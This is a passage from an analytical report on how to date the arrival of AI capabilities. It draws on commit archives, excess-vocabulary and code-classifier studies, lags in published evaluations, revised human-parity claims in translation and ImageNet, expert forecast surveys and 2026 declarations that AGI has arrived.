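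A third count helps explain the gap. On 20 October 2025, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for Claude's co-author address and found about 2.7 million commits, roughly three times the census figure at nearly the same date. Wider coverage therefore accounts for a factor of about three, and growth over the next three months accounts for the other factor of about three. This split is approximate because the search counts are, but user numbers also point to fast growth. Two thirds of the 185,517 authors in Quispe and Xu's data first used Claude after September 2025, including 52,215 in January 2026 alone.

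The archive also takes time to collect new commits, so it undercounts the most recent months. This delay distorts percentages less than counts, as long as the archive misses human and AI commits at the same rate. In the census's next copy, Claude's total for December 2025 to April 2026 was 886,122 commits, hardly more than before. But among projects with any labelled AI commits, the AI share of non-bot commits rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March.

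An undercount has little effect on the date of the first trace, but a much larger one on the date when use reached a given level. The census dates Claude Code's first commits to March 2025, within weeks of its release on 24 February, even though it missed most later commits. For levels of use, as with errors in time horizons, the shift depends on the doubling time. A method that finds half the commits gives a date one doubling time too late, and one that finds a quarter gives a date two doubling times too late.

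Between the end of June and the end of September 2025, the number of people who had ever used Claude in a public commit grew from 13,451 to 60,151, doubling about every six weeks. If commits grew at the same pace, a search that found only a third of them would put the estimated date a little over two months late. Searching only for Claude's bot account, which recovered 3.3% of the commits in the census, would put it nearly seven months late.

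Some methods miss an agent almost completely. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commits with AIDev, a separate collection of agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the October 2025 archive |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

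Codex's work usually enters a project through a pull request, and the merge often removes the agent's name from the commit record, so a search of commits alone would find little of Codex's work. Searching only pull requests, however, would miss 79% of the repositories where the census found Claude Code over the same months.

### Searching where there should be nothing

Khosravani and Mockus also searched a December 2024 copy of the archive for Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the agent mode of the code editor Cursor, and found no trace of them. This search for the 2025 agents was a negative control, a test in which a sound method should find nothing. If it had found signs of Claude Code before Claude Code existed, the tool's apparent start in 2025 would have been worthless as evidence. The same procedure found 471,794 commits by Dependabot, an older bot that updates the outside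 code a project relies on, which showed that the search could find a bot that was there.

The control is more informative for some agents than for others. The lack of Cursor commits in 2024 is uninformative, because the same method found none in October 2025, when Cursor was credited with tens of thousands of pull requests. The control also applies to particular products rather than to capabilities. The December 2024 archive already held 25,215 commits made with Aider, some from as early as June 2024, and 7,972 by the open-source agent OpenHands. So the search supports an earliest possible date for Claude Code, which we already knew from its release, but not for AI that can edit a repository.

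The earliest trace of a capability needs checking by hand because archive records can conflict. The October 2025 copy of the archive dates the first commit by GitHub Copilot's agent to November 2024, but the December 2024 copy contains no commits by the agent. The archive may have picked the commit up late, or the commit's date may be wrong. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 search results from the later copies by hand, but none from the December 2024 copy.

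### Dating text that carries no label

Most AI use is unlabeled, but researchers can detect it across thousands of published texts because language models overuse certain words. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) adapted the method used to estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. They extended each word's 2021–22 trend in biomedical abstracts to 2024 and measured how far its actual use exceeded that projection. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" appeared in an extra 4.5% of all abstracts, so at least 4.5% had probably passed through a language model. Combining many such words gives a higher minimum of 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, according to the published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025).

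Words also go in and out of fashion without AI, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected frequency by even one percentage point. Covid produced large excesses, but nearly all of them were in words about subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024 the excess words were mostly stylistic verbs and adjectives.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned the minimum into an estimate. Suppose a share β of papers had AI help, and a word appears in a share *h* of unassisted papers and *a* of assisted ones. The share of all papers with the word is then

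*q* = (1 − β)*h* + β*a*, so β = (*q* − *h*)/(*a* − *h*)

Nobody can observe *a*, but it can't exceed 1, so β is at least (*q* − *h*)/(1 − *h*). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against an expected 33%. The difference is 17 points, but the formula gives a minimum of 25% for β. If the set of words is large enough, nearly every assisted text contains at least one of them, so *a* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. By this method, 31% of the 2024 abstracts had AI help, and so did 89% of full papers by December 2025.

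The estimates start to rise in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their statistical error is small. For abstracts, the yearly estimates have a standard error of about two points, and use grew by about 1.8 points a month between 2023 and 2024. A rise of two standard errors would therefore take just over two months to appear, plus the time between writing and publishing a paper.

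Including 2022 in the baseline causes a less visible error. Any AI use that year would raise the expected frequencies instead of counting as excess, so the method could not have found a start in 2022. A baseline that ended in 2020 would be a fairer test. The marker words also come from 2024, so an earlier model that overused different words would be harder to detect. Later estimates are also uncertain because, as Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge, people may copy the models' style or deliberately avoid it, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

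### Recognising code written by AI

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, which are short, self-contained blocks of code. The human-written examples came mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. Given one human and one AI function from outside its training set, the classifier rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

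One study estimated how much code was written with AI, using 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024. In the United States, the estimated share rose from zero in 2020 to 30.1% by December 2024. It jumped soon after the June 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, which at first only suggested code as a programmer typed. It jumped again after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Any such classifier will miss some AI-written functions and flag some human-written ones. If it flags a share *t* of AI functions and a share *f* of human ones, and the true AI share is *s*, it flags *st* + (1 − *s*)*f* of everything. *f* can be measured on code from before AI, where every flag is a false alarm. The start of AI use is detectable only when the flagged share rises above the usual variation in *f*. The estimated start will be too early if human style drifts towards what the classifier takes for AI, and too late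 if the first AI tools wrote code unlike the training examples. But slow drift wouldn't produce sudden jumps just after releases, so the timing is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The classifier also gives a much earlier start date for AI coding than the labelled traces do. Robbes and colleagues found so little agent use in 2024 that they dropped the year from their analysis, while Daniotti and colleagues found that AI was writing nearly a third of the functions in American code by the end of that year. Both findings can be right, because tools that complete code inside an editor leave no label, and writing a function that a programmer keeps is a much lower threshold than carrying out a whole task. AI had probably met the lower threshold by the second half of 2021.

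### Use can lag behind ability or run ahead of it

A labelled commit that a project accepted is a sighting, so it gives a latest possible date for the arrival of some capability, but it is hard to tell which one. Agents' commits are fairly substantial. Robbes and colleagues found that they add a median of 31 lines, against 11 for people's, and that two thirds of a sample of 790 Claude commits added features or fixed bugs. In the census, programmers later undid 1.1% of Claude's commits and 1.6% of human ones in the same projects. This looks like useful work, but a commit doesn't record how many attempts failed first or how much a person corrected.

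Use often starts long after a model becomes able to do the work. One reason is that some people need the help more than others. In 2025, 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea showed signs of AI help, compared with 28% of those from the United Kingdom, although the models could write English equally well for both. Price matters too, because an agent calls its model many times for each task. Companies can pay for that more easily than volunteers, so public repositories may understate use in industry. Habit and policy also vary between organisations. About a quarter of Microsoft's projects had agent files by February 2026, compared with 2% at the software company HashiCorp, while the home-automation project ioBroker added them to all 48 of its repositories very quickly. Rules may explain part of the gap between countries in the code data, where the AI share in December 2024 was 11.7% in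 China and 15.4% in Russia.

Even a keen user's first trace in the records appears somewhat after their first use, since their first sessions may be private or produce no commit. Quispe and Xu allow a month for this delay, and allowing two months doesn't change their results.

People also use tools that don't yet work well. Of the 58,594 authors who first used Claude between April and September 2025, only 36,718 remained after Quispe and Xu removed bots and anyone with fewer than five Claude commits. Some of those removed were bots, but many were evidently people who tried the agent and left few further traces. A configuration file is even weaker evidence, because 36% of the projects with a Claude configuration file had no labelled Claude commits in the same copy of the archive. Continued use doesn't prove that a tool helps, either. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them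 faster when it had slowed them down.

The absence of traces is harder to interpret than their presence, because traces can be suppressed or removed. A programmer can switch off Claude's co-author line with one setting, and Robbes and colleagues found a project that automatically strips the labels Codex adds. The first trace therefore doesn't establish the earliest date the capability could have arrived.

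Records of output can show whether AI use produced much, and so far it seems to have produced less than the activity suggests. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that a programmer who goes from no AI to having it write 30% of functions makes only 2.4% more commits. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between coding and releases. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

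That gap could exist even if the extra code is good. Suppose coding makes up a share *c* of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while planning, reviewing and testing take as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *c* + *c*/2.8), which equals 1.3 when *c* is about 36%. AI could therefore have become very good at coding and still have raised releases by only 30%. But downloads did not rise to match, so if the threshold is producing software that more people want to use, neither commits nor releases can show when AI reached it.

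## How late do publications run, and which announced dates were later moved?

Researchers who report that AI cannot do something have often tested a model that others had already surpassed, so dating the failure by the paper's publication puts the capability's arrival too late. Company announcements of a first tend to put it too early, because the first test a system passes is often an easy one.

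### The age of the models in published tests

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in research papers lagged behind the best available. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, such as answering medical questions, and gave a numerical result. For each paper, they compared the best tested model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

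They could make this comparison for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, and it grew by 4.07 points a year.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later, scores 149.9. At that pace, a gap of 10.45 points is about twelve months. This conversion is rough because it rests on two models from one company, and Opus is the more expensive line. OpenAI's GPT-5 had also reached 150 in August 2025, more than three months before Opus 4.5. Measuring from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 instead would make the gap only seven months. Using the average pace of the best models over the whole period, about 12.5 points a year, would make it ten months.

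The test date is a bigger source of uncertainty. Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text state it. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The table shows how much this and other choices matter.

| Papers and assumption | Median gap (ECI points) | Months, from the two Claude models | Months, from the average pace |
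|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, undated tests 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| All papers, undated tests on publication day | 14.84 | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| All papers, undated tests a year before publication | 3.83 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Only papers that state their test date | 3.52 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Without papers that mention "ChatGPT" with no version | 7.49 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Only journal articles | 12.63 | 14.4 | 12.1 |
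| Only preprints | 2.91 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The 746 papers that state their test date have a median gap of 3.52 points, about a third of the main figure. Authors careful enough to give the date may also choose newer models. The papers with available full text also come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap for 2024 was 2.21 points, probably because few models had clearly surpassed GPT-4 by then. The assumed 180 days may also be too short, since assuming a full year lowers the figure for all papers to nearly the same level. Researchers do test outdated models, but the typical model could have been about three months to a year behind when they tested it.

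Unversioned mentions of "ChatGPT" also inflate the gap. OpenAI has offered many models under that name, and Gringras and Salahshoor treated 1,897 papers with such mentions as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest candidate with a score. The full text names the model in 189 of them. The assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of these and too small in none. Excluding all papers with such mentions reduces the median to 7.49 points, but it also removes some papers that did use an old model.

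Using the same 180-day delay for both probably exaggerates the difference between journals and preprints. A preprint can appear within weeks of the test, while a journal article may take much longer than six months. As a result, preprints are compared with a frontier that is too old, and many journal articles with one that is too new.

Papers are further behind the frontier when they are published than when their tests were run. At publication, the tested models trail the best available ones by 14.84 points, or well over a year of progress. The gap is growing by 4.07 points a year, which is about four months of progress at the frontier's average pace. In papers from the first quarter of 2026, the best model tested was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

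Medical research shows a similar trend in calendar time. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a study to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. Some increase was inevitable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023. The average would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families, so their move to newer models prevented a little over half of that increase.

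Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, used the oldest models. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this lag more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials, because trials of model families still under development were no further behind than other studies. But there were only 22 such trials, and the comparison could count a slow study as a poor choice of model. This would happen if researchers began a trial with a current model in 2023 and the developer discontinued it before they published in 2025.

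### Old models and negative results

A test of an old model can be evidence that a capability existed by the model's release date, but not that it was still missing when the paper came out. Suppose a paper published in January 2026 reports that the original GPT-4o fails at a legal task. That failure doesn't show whether models released in the twenty months after GPT-4o could do the task. If GPT-4o passes, the capability had probably arrived by May 2024, as long as the prompts and tools in the test were available by then. A positive result with an old model can therefore give a better date than one with a new model, but only if readers use the model's release date instead of the paper's.

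Authors who report failures don't seem to choose worse models than authors who report successes. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, though they had expected them to be further behind. The difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 0.79 closer to 0.20 further behind). The models in negative papers were 0.90 points further behind in journals but 1.72 points closer in preprints. These subgroup results are weak evidence because the analysis included many such comparisons and didn't correct for their number.

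The wording of abstracts makes the problem worse. About 52.5% draw conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested, and the odds of this rose by 23% a year. A language model classified the abstracts, and two people checked a sample. Using only one person's labels would have made the share 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person. A clinician who reads only such an abstract can't date the failure to the tested model's release. However, Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so nobody knows how many of the failures would have become successes.

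### Human parity in translation

Some premature announcements are shown to be wrong within days, such as the withdrawn 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Correcting others requires a new experiment.

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professional translators. They tested it on articles from the 2017 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time with one translation, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the sentence's meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and the human translations it had commissioned averaged 68.5.

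Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. Careless raters or a small sample can hide a real difference, which makes parity easier to claim under this definition. Microsoft collected at least 1,827 ratings for each system, so the sample was fairly large, but the raters could still have missed errors that a professional would notice. The company also said the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

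Five months later, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed the same translations to professional translators and asked which was better. On single sentences, the professionals were no better than the crowd at telling human translations from machine ones. They preferred the human version for accuracy in 86 of the 189 judgements that were not ties. On whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, a statistically significant majority. Other professionals, who judged only the quality of the English, preferred the human version in 99 of 143 comparisons of whole articles.

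The single-sentence test missed inconsistencies between sentences. In one article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system gave it three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". Each name might pass in a sentence on its own, but together they would confuse the reader.

The source texts were also too easy. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the Chinese sentences in the test set were originally written in English. The competition's organisers had paid people to translate them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the sentences originally written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary than the translated ones.

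Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three other bilingual people rank the translations with the surrounding sentences visible. For text originally written in Chinese, the human version was clearly better, and the professionals saw a larger difference than the others did. Microsoft's system ranked slightly higher for text originally written in English, but the difference was not significant. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's ratings from crowd workers and found that even these scored the human translations significantly higher for sentences originally written in Chinese.

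This last result is the strongest evidence against the 2018 date because it comes from changing only which sentences are counted. It conflicts somewhat with Läubli and colleagues' finding of a tie on single sentences, since they used only articles written in Chinese. But their sample was much smaller, so they may have missed a modest difference.

Neither study gives a new arrival date, because Microsoft's system failed the stricter tests. If the threshold is matching professionals on whole news articles written in Chinese, this system's date must be later than March 2018. The date was probably later for all systems, because the leading ones still translated each sentence separately and so had no way to keep an app's name consistent.

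The 2019 competition brought further claims of human parity, which *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) proposed common standards. In November 2024 the competition's organisers still considered machine translation unsolved, according to the subtitle of Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

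Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) called for an end to easy test sets in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They used harder texts, gave the systems whole documents of several paragraphs and had professionals mark the errors. By then machine translation of general text was close to human quality in several languages, though translations of long financial documents still fell short.

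*REBEAL* (November 2026) went further, claiming in its subtitle that human reference translations are no longer the best. The significance of this claim depends on who wrote the references. In Microsoft's 2018 test, the competition's official human translation scored 62.1, well below both Microsoft's system and the translations the company had commissioned. If Microsoft had used the official version as its human baseline, it could have announced superhuman translation that year.

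Machine translation of whole Chinese–English news articles probably reached parity with good professional translators between March 2018 and November 2026, most likely in the later part of that period, when large language models had replaced systems that translated one sentence at a time. The competition's detailed error ratings can't always narrow this range. For example, the 2022 Chinese-to-English set includes no ratings of a human translation.

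### Human level on ImageNet

Hassan and colleagues opened their paper with a list of tasks on which they said computers had already reached human level. One was ImageNet, a benchmark in which a system sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The announced date for human-level performance on ImageNet was also later moved.

The original claim came from Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). Their system made errors on 4.94% of images, compared with 5.1% for a human. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses. The human figure came from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised and then labelled 1,500 images. With that many images, the figure has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, more than three times the system's lead. A second person, who had practised less, made errors on about 12%. *Delving Deep into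 Rectifiers* warned that its result did not mean that computers saw better than people in general.

The labels were also a problem, because ImageNet accepts only one per photograph, even if the photograph shows several things. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected five people's judgments on each plausible label for the benchmark's 50,000 validation images. It kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and discarded the other 3,163 images because no label was good enough. The discarded images make up 6.3% of the set, more than the error rate of either the computer or the human in 2015.

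The categories also put people at a disadvantage. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it infeasible to ask untrained people to choose among all 1,000 categories. Someone may recognise a dog and still be marked wrong because they don't know the breed or forgot that it was on the list. The 2015 comparison therefore partly measured how well a person had learned the list.

Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues ran a fairer test in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They trained five people on the categories and counted any valid label as correct. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), these people labelled 1,000 images, and a panel of experts reviewed their answers and the models'. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) explains that researchers score a model by discarding the problematic images and averaging its per-category accuracies,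 so that common categories don't dominate.

Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five people, so the stricter test moves the date from 2015 to 2020. Even then, people were about four percentage points more accurate than the best model on the 590 categories of inanimate objects. On ImageNetV2, a replica of the benchmark with new photographs, the difference on objects was about ten points. People did equally well on both sets, but every model did worse on the new one, which suggests that the models had become partly specialised in the original benchmark.

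*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a later review of the mistakes that leading models made on ImageNet. Nearly half of the apparent mistakes were other valid labels, so the benchmark had underrated the models. But human reviewers could readily identify about 40% as real mistakes. A model can match people's average accuracy and still make mistakes that hardly any person would make.

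The best models had already matched people on the original benchmark in 2020, so by 2025–2026 they are very probably ahead. It is less clear when they caught up on objects and new photographs. To date that, trained people and successive models would have to label the same new images under Shankar's rules.

### What a paper must state

A test is useful for dating a capability only if the authors state the exact model version, the settings and the date of the test. If the developer has not changed that version since its release, readers can date a pass by the release. If the authors name only a product whose model keeps changing, the test date is the best substitute. Without a test date, readers have to use the publication date, which could be more than a year too late.

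Test settings matter most when a model fails, because better elicitation might have produced a pass, but few papers report them. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 36 of 3,052 papers gave every setting that applied. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem before answering, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts state whether the mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts state whether the model had access to tools.

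Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the possible effect with SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 solves 80.8% of the benchmark's problems with the best settings, and they estimate that nine successive downgrades would cut this to 9.9%. The estimate is speculative because only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on the benchmark. Those three also switch to older models, so the total drop overstates the effect of settings alone.

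The proposed VERSIO-AI checklist has 13 items, three of which journals would require before considering a paper. Authors would have to give the exact model version, state whether reasoning was on, and say whether their claim is about the best available AI or a cheaper model, which would take about two sentences. The test date is not one of the three, but a separate specification of the checklist requires both the date and the version. That specification is better for dating capabilities, but it should also require the settings.

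A claim of human parity also needs a description of the people involved and what they were shown. Microsoft gave few details about its crowd workers in 2018, but it released the translations and ratings, and within five months outside researchers had used them to challenge the date it had claimed for parity.

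## How far can expert testimony fix a date?

Microsoft's data let outsiders check its claim, but experts who say that AI can now do something often provide nothing others can check. The value of their testimony then depends on exactly what they were judging, what they had seen and what they stood to gain.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would manage 32 fairly narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at poker. For each task, the researchers estimated the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

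*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) checked whether any AI system had publicly met each of 32 milestones by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because a laboratory might need a year to build something feasible, Levermore used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. Those forecasts implied that about nine milestones would be met. Levermore judged that ten had been, including transcribing speech as well as people do and writing simple Python programs. The other 22 had not, including folding laundry and winning at the video game Angry Birds.

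The count of ten is uncertain, even though every milestone had a written description. Levermore's 90% confidence interval for the number AI had met was 7 to 15. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander went through the same list and counted eleven, because he accepted AI's high-school history essays and Levermore did not.

A group of experts can also get the total right and the individual tasks wrong. The Brier score measures accuracy task by task:

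Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore's post on the AI Impacts site gives the researchers a score of 0.21, while the version on the group's blog gives 0.19. Calculating the score from the published table of milestones gives 0.21, so that figure is probably right.

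A forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. By this measure, the researchers knew roughly how much AI would achieve but had little idea which tasks would come first. The method is somewhat unfair to them because it rounds probabilities down. A task with a 10% chance at five years and a 50% chance at ten counts as 10%, and six of the ten successes were close to that case.

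Levermore also warned that counting only public achievements probably makes the total too low. When the post appeared on 1 March 2023, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 but not yet announced it. If GPT-4 could already write a good history essay, AI had met that milestone, and an outside judge could easily have missed it.

### Experts who missed what had already happened

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and about 740 researchers, most of them new. The median respondent expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. The program Pluribus had already beaten top professionals in 2019, and all three people who judged the milestones agreed that this met the poker milestone. Respondents also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2025, but Alexander dates that ability to 2021.

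Respondents may have suspected a trick, since asking how many years something will take implies that it hasn't happened. Alexander replies that they did just as badly where there was no trick. The judges credited ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed, with five further milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away. This only partly answers the objection, because failing to foresee ChatGPT is a different mistake from not having heard of Pluribus.

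The most likely explanation is that few of the respondents followed poker programs. The survey went to people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, and someone who works on computer vision has no particular reason to know how well AI plays poker. One poker researcher would have known more about this than the other 740 respondents combined.

Many respondents also seem to have made up their answers on the spot. In 2016, AI Impacts asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, and the median answer was ten years. When it instead asked for the chance within ten years, the median was 27.5%. Two very similar questions about when machines could do all human work got median answers of 45 years and 122 years.

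A more recent panel had better information, but its forecasts still lagged behind progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If horizons double every four months, the longest would reach the experts' year-end figure about two weeks later.

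AI's horizon only appeared to double in eighteen days, because Anthropic had already built Mythos and the panel started from the last number METR had published. Experts who learn about AI from benchmarks are subject to the same delays as those benchmarks, so their agreement with a benchmark adds little evidence. The same experts predicted that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. At a four-month doubling time, AI would reach it about five and a half months after the Mythos result.

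### Declaring that general intelligence has arrived

The surveys at least described each task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but the experts who announce its arrival often don't say which people or which work they mean.

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. Two of the four are philosophers, one is a computer scientist and one a linguist, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They point out that people judge whether someone is intelligent from a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence, not a single decisive test. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises this evidence in three tiers, from lowest to highest: basic literacy and adequate conversation; gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level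 problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think that current models have reached the two lower tiers. Hardly any human reaches the top one, so demanding it of AI would imply that most people lack general intelligence too. This is a good argument against setting the threshold at genius, but it doesn't establish that the middle tier is the right threshold, since a person with a PhD can usually also do many ordinary things that an olympiad doesn't test. A reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" and that the question itself is the bigger problem. Chen and colleagues offer February 2026 as the latest possible date for AI to have reached a threshold of conversation and expert problem solving, but they don't try to say when it first did.

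Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has given more than one date. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved, but added that the company wouldn't have to keep that value, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* In the same interview he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

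On 6 September, three days after OpenAI introduced its GPT-6 Astra model, Huang posted that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Roytburg (2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*) counts two earlier declarations by Huang and reports that he didn't mention the billion-dollar company this time. If Huang was right in March, AGI can't have arrived with Astra. He may have had a higher threshold in mind in September, but he never stated it.

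Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful than most of the headlines about him. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him at a briefing before the launch, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that hadn't happened. He thought most people's threshold would be crossed somewhere within a range of three models: the previous one, Astra or the next one.

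He went further and said that, for him personally, AI was there. The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, cites the Stratechery interview for that line. ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* reports it as an answer to a question at the press briefing, which is probably right. A careless reader who found both reports could count the same remark twice.

### Astra beside the proposed tests

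AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. It therefore compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored lower on realistic office tasks (59.3% on Agents' Last Exam) and on automating whole workflows (41.4% on AutomationBench).

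Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society is right not to credit Astra with the discovery, because a threshold of *general* intelligence requires one system to have all the abilities.

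Several of the tests would have given a date before Astra's release, and some couldn't be applied to Astra. The AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Other proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been evaluated on Astra.

Kahn describes two recent attempts at a more exact definition. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues divided intelligence into ten domains and set the threshold at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored 57%. In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed testing ten mental faculties and requiring AI to match the median adult in all of them. They also offered prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing benchmarks measure worst.

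The most practical threshold comes from a bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, they listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that AI able to do eight of them by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

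The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a more economic threshold. A commercially available system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question settles when most of the panel agree that such a system exists, so the panel is forecasting when the system will be recognised, which could be well after it arrives.

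| Threshold for general intelligence | Evidence or forecast | What it implies for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for human in conversation | Earlier GPT models, according to the AGI Society | Before September 2026 |
| Conversation and expert problem solving | Met, according to Chen and colleagues | By February 2026 |
| A well-educated adult in ten domains | GPT-5 scored 57% | Probably after August 2025 |
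| The median adult in ten faculties | Five still lacked good tests in March 2026 | Unknown |
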